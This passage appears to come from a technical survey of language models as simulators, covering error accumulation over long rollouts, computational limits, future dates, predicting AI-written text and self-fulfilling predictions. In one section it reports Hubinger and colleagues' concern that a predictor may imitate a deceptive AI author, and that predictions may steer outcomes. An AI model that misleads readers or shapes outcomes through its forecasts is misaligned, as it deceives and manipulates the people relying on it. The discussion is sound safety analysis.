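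Tracking each part separately loses nothing when the parts are independent given the tokens. The researchers also made the parts slightly dependent, so that separate tracking was less accurate. The networks still learned to track the parts separately early in training, and only later added dimensions to recover the lost accuracy. For 100 three-state parts, separate tracking takes 200 dimensions, while tracking every combination takes about $5 \times 10^{47}$. No computer could store that many numbers, so a simulator of a world with many linked parts has to ignore most of the links. Hubinger and co-workers expect a good language model to represent the immediate surroundings of a text's author in some detail and distant events more coarsely, because extra detail about distant events improves predictions less and less.

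### Errors over a long rollout

A model can be almost exactly right about each token and still be clearly wrong about long texts. Let $P$ be the true process and $Q$ the model. Each gives a document a probability that is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between them is a sum with one term per token. Averaging over documents from the true process gives

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\Big[D\big(P(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

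where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the first section, $x_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, and $T$ is the length of the document. The divergence of whole documents is the sum of the average divergences at each step. If the model's excess loss is 0.001 per token (the units are nats, since the logarithms are natural), a document of 10,000 tokens has a divergence of 10. The true process then gives its documents about 22,000 times the probability that the model gives them, taking a geometric average.

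The walker on the ring, who moves by 1 or by 5 with equal probability, shows how a small error at each step becomes detectable over a long walk. A model that always gives the move of 1 a probability of 0.522 has an excess loss of only 0.001 per step. A checker that knows both sets of probabilities could tell a real walk from a generated one 59% of the time over 100 steps, 76% over 1,000 steps, and 99% over 10,000 steps. A real walk of 10,000 steps has about 5,000 moves of 1 and a generated one about 5,220, while chance shifts either count by only about 50. This is consistent with Cao and Vempala's theorem, because their checkers examine a limited number of tokens at a time.

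Every move in the generated walk is still legal, and for many purposes slightly overusing one move would not matter. Errors do more harm when they change the situation from which the model continues. The formula does not measure this added harm, because it averages over text from the true process and not over the model's own rollouts.

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step, and after one mistake every later step is wrong. Over 100 steps it will make about 5 wrong steps on average, compared with 0.1 if it recovered at once. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of wrong steps, as long as mistakes are still rare. At 10,000 steps, only about one rollout in 22,000 would contain no mistakes.

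How fast errors grow therefore depends on whether a model can recover from its mistakes as well as how often it makes them. The ring model can recover from any mistake because its next move depends only on its present position. The taxi models trained on shortest routes almost never recovered, because their data contained no wrong turns.

### Limits on computation

A predictor with all the relevant information may still be unable to calculate the answer within its fixed amount of computation per token, as with pages that print a hash before its message.

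If the message is a random string of 128 binary digits, the hash may determine it completely, so in principle a perfect predictor gives the right message a probability close to 1. Trying every possibility takes up to $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ attempts, or about ten trillion years at $10^{18}$ attempts per second. Nobody has proved that there is no faster method, but the security of much internet traffic depends on problems of this kind being hard.

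Small differences grow rapidly in chaotic systems, so both missing information and missing computation limit how well they can be predicted. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, an error of a thousandth of a degree grows to about one degree after ten doublings, or 20 days. Measuring ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by less than a week. If a page gives today's weather only in whole degrees, that barely narrows down next month's weather, and the best predictor of the page can only spread its probability over the possibilities. This uncertainty doesn't make it a worse predictor of the text, because the text doesn't contain the missing digits.

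Another page might give an exact starting number, a chaotic formula, and the result of applying the formula a million times. The starting number and the formula determine the result. The author's program applied the formula a million times in order, but a network with 100 layers can carry out only about 100 sequential stages before it has to produce the next token. Unless the formula has a shortcut, the network cannot compute the result.

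A model can do more computation by writing out intermediate steps. But if the pages in its training data omit those steps, a model that writes them no longer matches the distribution of those pages. A simulator with limited computation may therefore have to produce text unlike its training data to follow the process that generated that data.

### Coverage of conditions

A simulator can match the process under every condition only if the training data include the conditions that matter or the model's inductive bias supplies what is missing. If 30 yes-or-no conditions affect an outcome, they have more than a billion combinations, and no dataset is likely to cover them all. If the outcome is built from small effects that each depend on at most three conditions, there are only 32,480 cases to learn. A model benefits from this only if its inductive bias favours rules of that form, and such a model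 will be wrong if the real effects involve more conditions at once.

Dates are a hard case because every training text comes from the past. To test how a model treats future dates, Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 excerpts from newspaper articles and asked whether they were authentic. The model often rejected an article dated after 2022 but accepted the same article with an earlier date. It was also inconsistent, and might reject an article dated 2050 but accept it with the date 2100. It missed plain clues too, such as a report of midterm elections in an odd-numbered year. The researchers tentatively concluded that the model treats text from the future as fiction.

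One proposal is to train a model on texts in order of date, so that it always has to predict text later than what it has already seen. Developers could also attach the real date and web address to every document, which would let a user ask for an article from a named site on a future date. Neither method gives the model examples of variation in a condition that has always been the same in the record, such as who owned the newspaper's fair.

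### Predicting text that models write

Future text is also hard to model because AI systems, possibly including the model itself, will have written much of it.

In one test by Hubinger and colleagues, a GPT-3.5 model wrote a short essay on the future of AI and stated at the end that an AI writer had written it. Post-training may have encouraged this answer, but it is also a reasonable inference from the essay. The inference becomes stronger as AI systems improve. An exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from human players in 1990 and from a computer by 2022. Since OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, a good predictor should also assign a high probability to an AI author when a prompt opens with a remarkable new proof. To match that author exactly, the predictor might need as much computation as the system that found the proof.

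Hubinger and co-workers worry mainly about safety. If the most likely author of an impressive text is an AI system that aims to mislead its readers, an accurate predictor will produce misleading text. They propose asking the model only for work that people could plausibly have done, which gives up some of the ability that makes it attractive.

If a prompt is a model's own earlier text and the model predicts what it will write next, whatever probabilities it gives are correct by definition, so they convey nothing about the subject of the text. The model may be able to distinguish its own text from a person's, because checking is often easier than generating. For example, a model that cannot find the factors of a very large number may print false ones, and multiplying them later would reveal the error. A capable model could then infer that no person with the right factors wrote the page, and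 continue it as the output of a model.

Predictions can also change what they predict. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and whose investors will read the answer. If the answer is 0.1, they withdraw, which makes 0.1 correct. If it is 0.9, they invest, which makes 0.9 correct. An answer of 0.8 is also correct, but only precariously. Accuracy alone therefore cannot determine which number a perfect predictor should give, and whatever does determine it also affects the company's future.

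Sometimes no answer is correct. Suppose everyone avoids a beach when the forecast gives at least a 50% chance of a crowd, and everyone goes when the forecast is lower. Any forecast below 50% then guarantees a crowd, and any other forecast guarantees an empty beach. According to Heitzig, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that correct public predictions were impossible, and in 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that one exists under certain conditions, mainly that people react gradually. If the true chance changes smoothly with the announced chance, the two must be equal at some announcement from 0 to 1.

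A predictor scored on accuracy may not choose any of the self-consistent answers. Suppose that near 0.9 the startup's true chance moves half as far as the announced chance. The self-consistent answer of 0.9 has an average log loss of 0.33. Announcing 0.95 raises the true chance to only 0.925, but the average loss falls to 0.27 because the outcome has become more certain, so the inaccurate answer scores better. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that, under reasonable assumptions about how predictions influence outcomes, the best-scoring reports are almost never self-consistent.

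Ordinary pretraining does not reward a model for taking into account how its predictions affect the outcome, because the texts exist before the model predicts them. Hubinger and colleagues point out that pretraining does not rule this out either. The training data contain no case in which the model's prediction affected the outcome, and none in which it should have had an effect but did not. A model could later take its influence into account or ignore it, and both would fit the data.

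One remedy is to ask what would happen if nobody read the answer. Heitzig objects that this describes the wrong world, since the person who asked is about to read it. Hubinger and colleagues add that other AI systems may predict the answer and act on it, even if no person does.

Heitzig proposes that the predictor report a range instead of a number, using a fixed rule that leaves it nothing to choose. In simple cases, the range runs from the chance of success with no announcement to the value the forecast would settle on if people kept asking again after each answer. If the startup would have a 0.3 chance with no forecast, and repeated announcements would lower it to 0.1, the predictor would answer "between 0.1 and 0.3". The rule still requires accurate estimates of how people would react to every possible answer. The range can also omit a self-fulfilling value such as 0.9, although Heitzig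 describes a wider version that includes all such values.

Self-reference mostly disappears when the question is about the past, because a forecast made now cannot affect what happened in 1815. Training a model only on old text also excludes AI-written text, except for what leaks in through data preparation.

### Impossible, costly and a matter of degree

Some of these requirements are impossible to meet in principle. Training on texts alone cannot determine what a process does under conditions that have zero probability in the texts, and it cannot distinguish two worlds that would produce the same texts. In the newspaper example, the entry is the same whether the fair was dry or wet, so a model needs other weather records to tell which it was. If visitors to a beach always do the opposite of what a forecast implies, no forecast about them can be right. No amount of computation or data of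 the same kind removes these limits.

Other requirements could be met in principle but take so much computation that nobody will meet them exactly. These include keeping a belief state that covers every combination of many linked causes and, unless someone finds a shortcut, reversing a strong hash. Long chaotic calculations need less computation, because the amount usually grows in proportion to their length, and a model that can write out its steps or run a program can often complete them.

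Accuracy over time and coverage are matters of degree. An excess loss of 0.001 per token is negligible in a paragraph but detectable in a book, and whether it does harm depends on how well the model recovers from its mistakes. Predictions in rare conditions become better constrained as the data include more of those conditions or as the model's inductive bias better matches how the process works. Approximate belief states are often good enough. For example, a reader can follow a detective story without weighing every combination of suspects.
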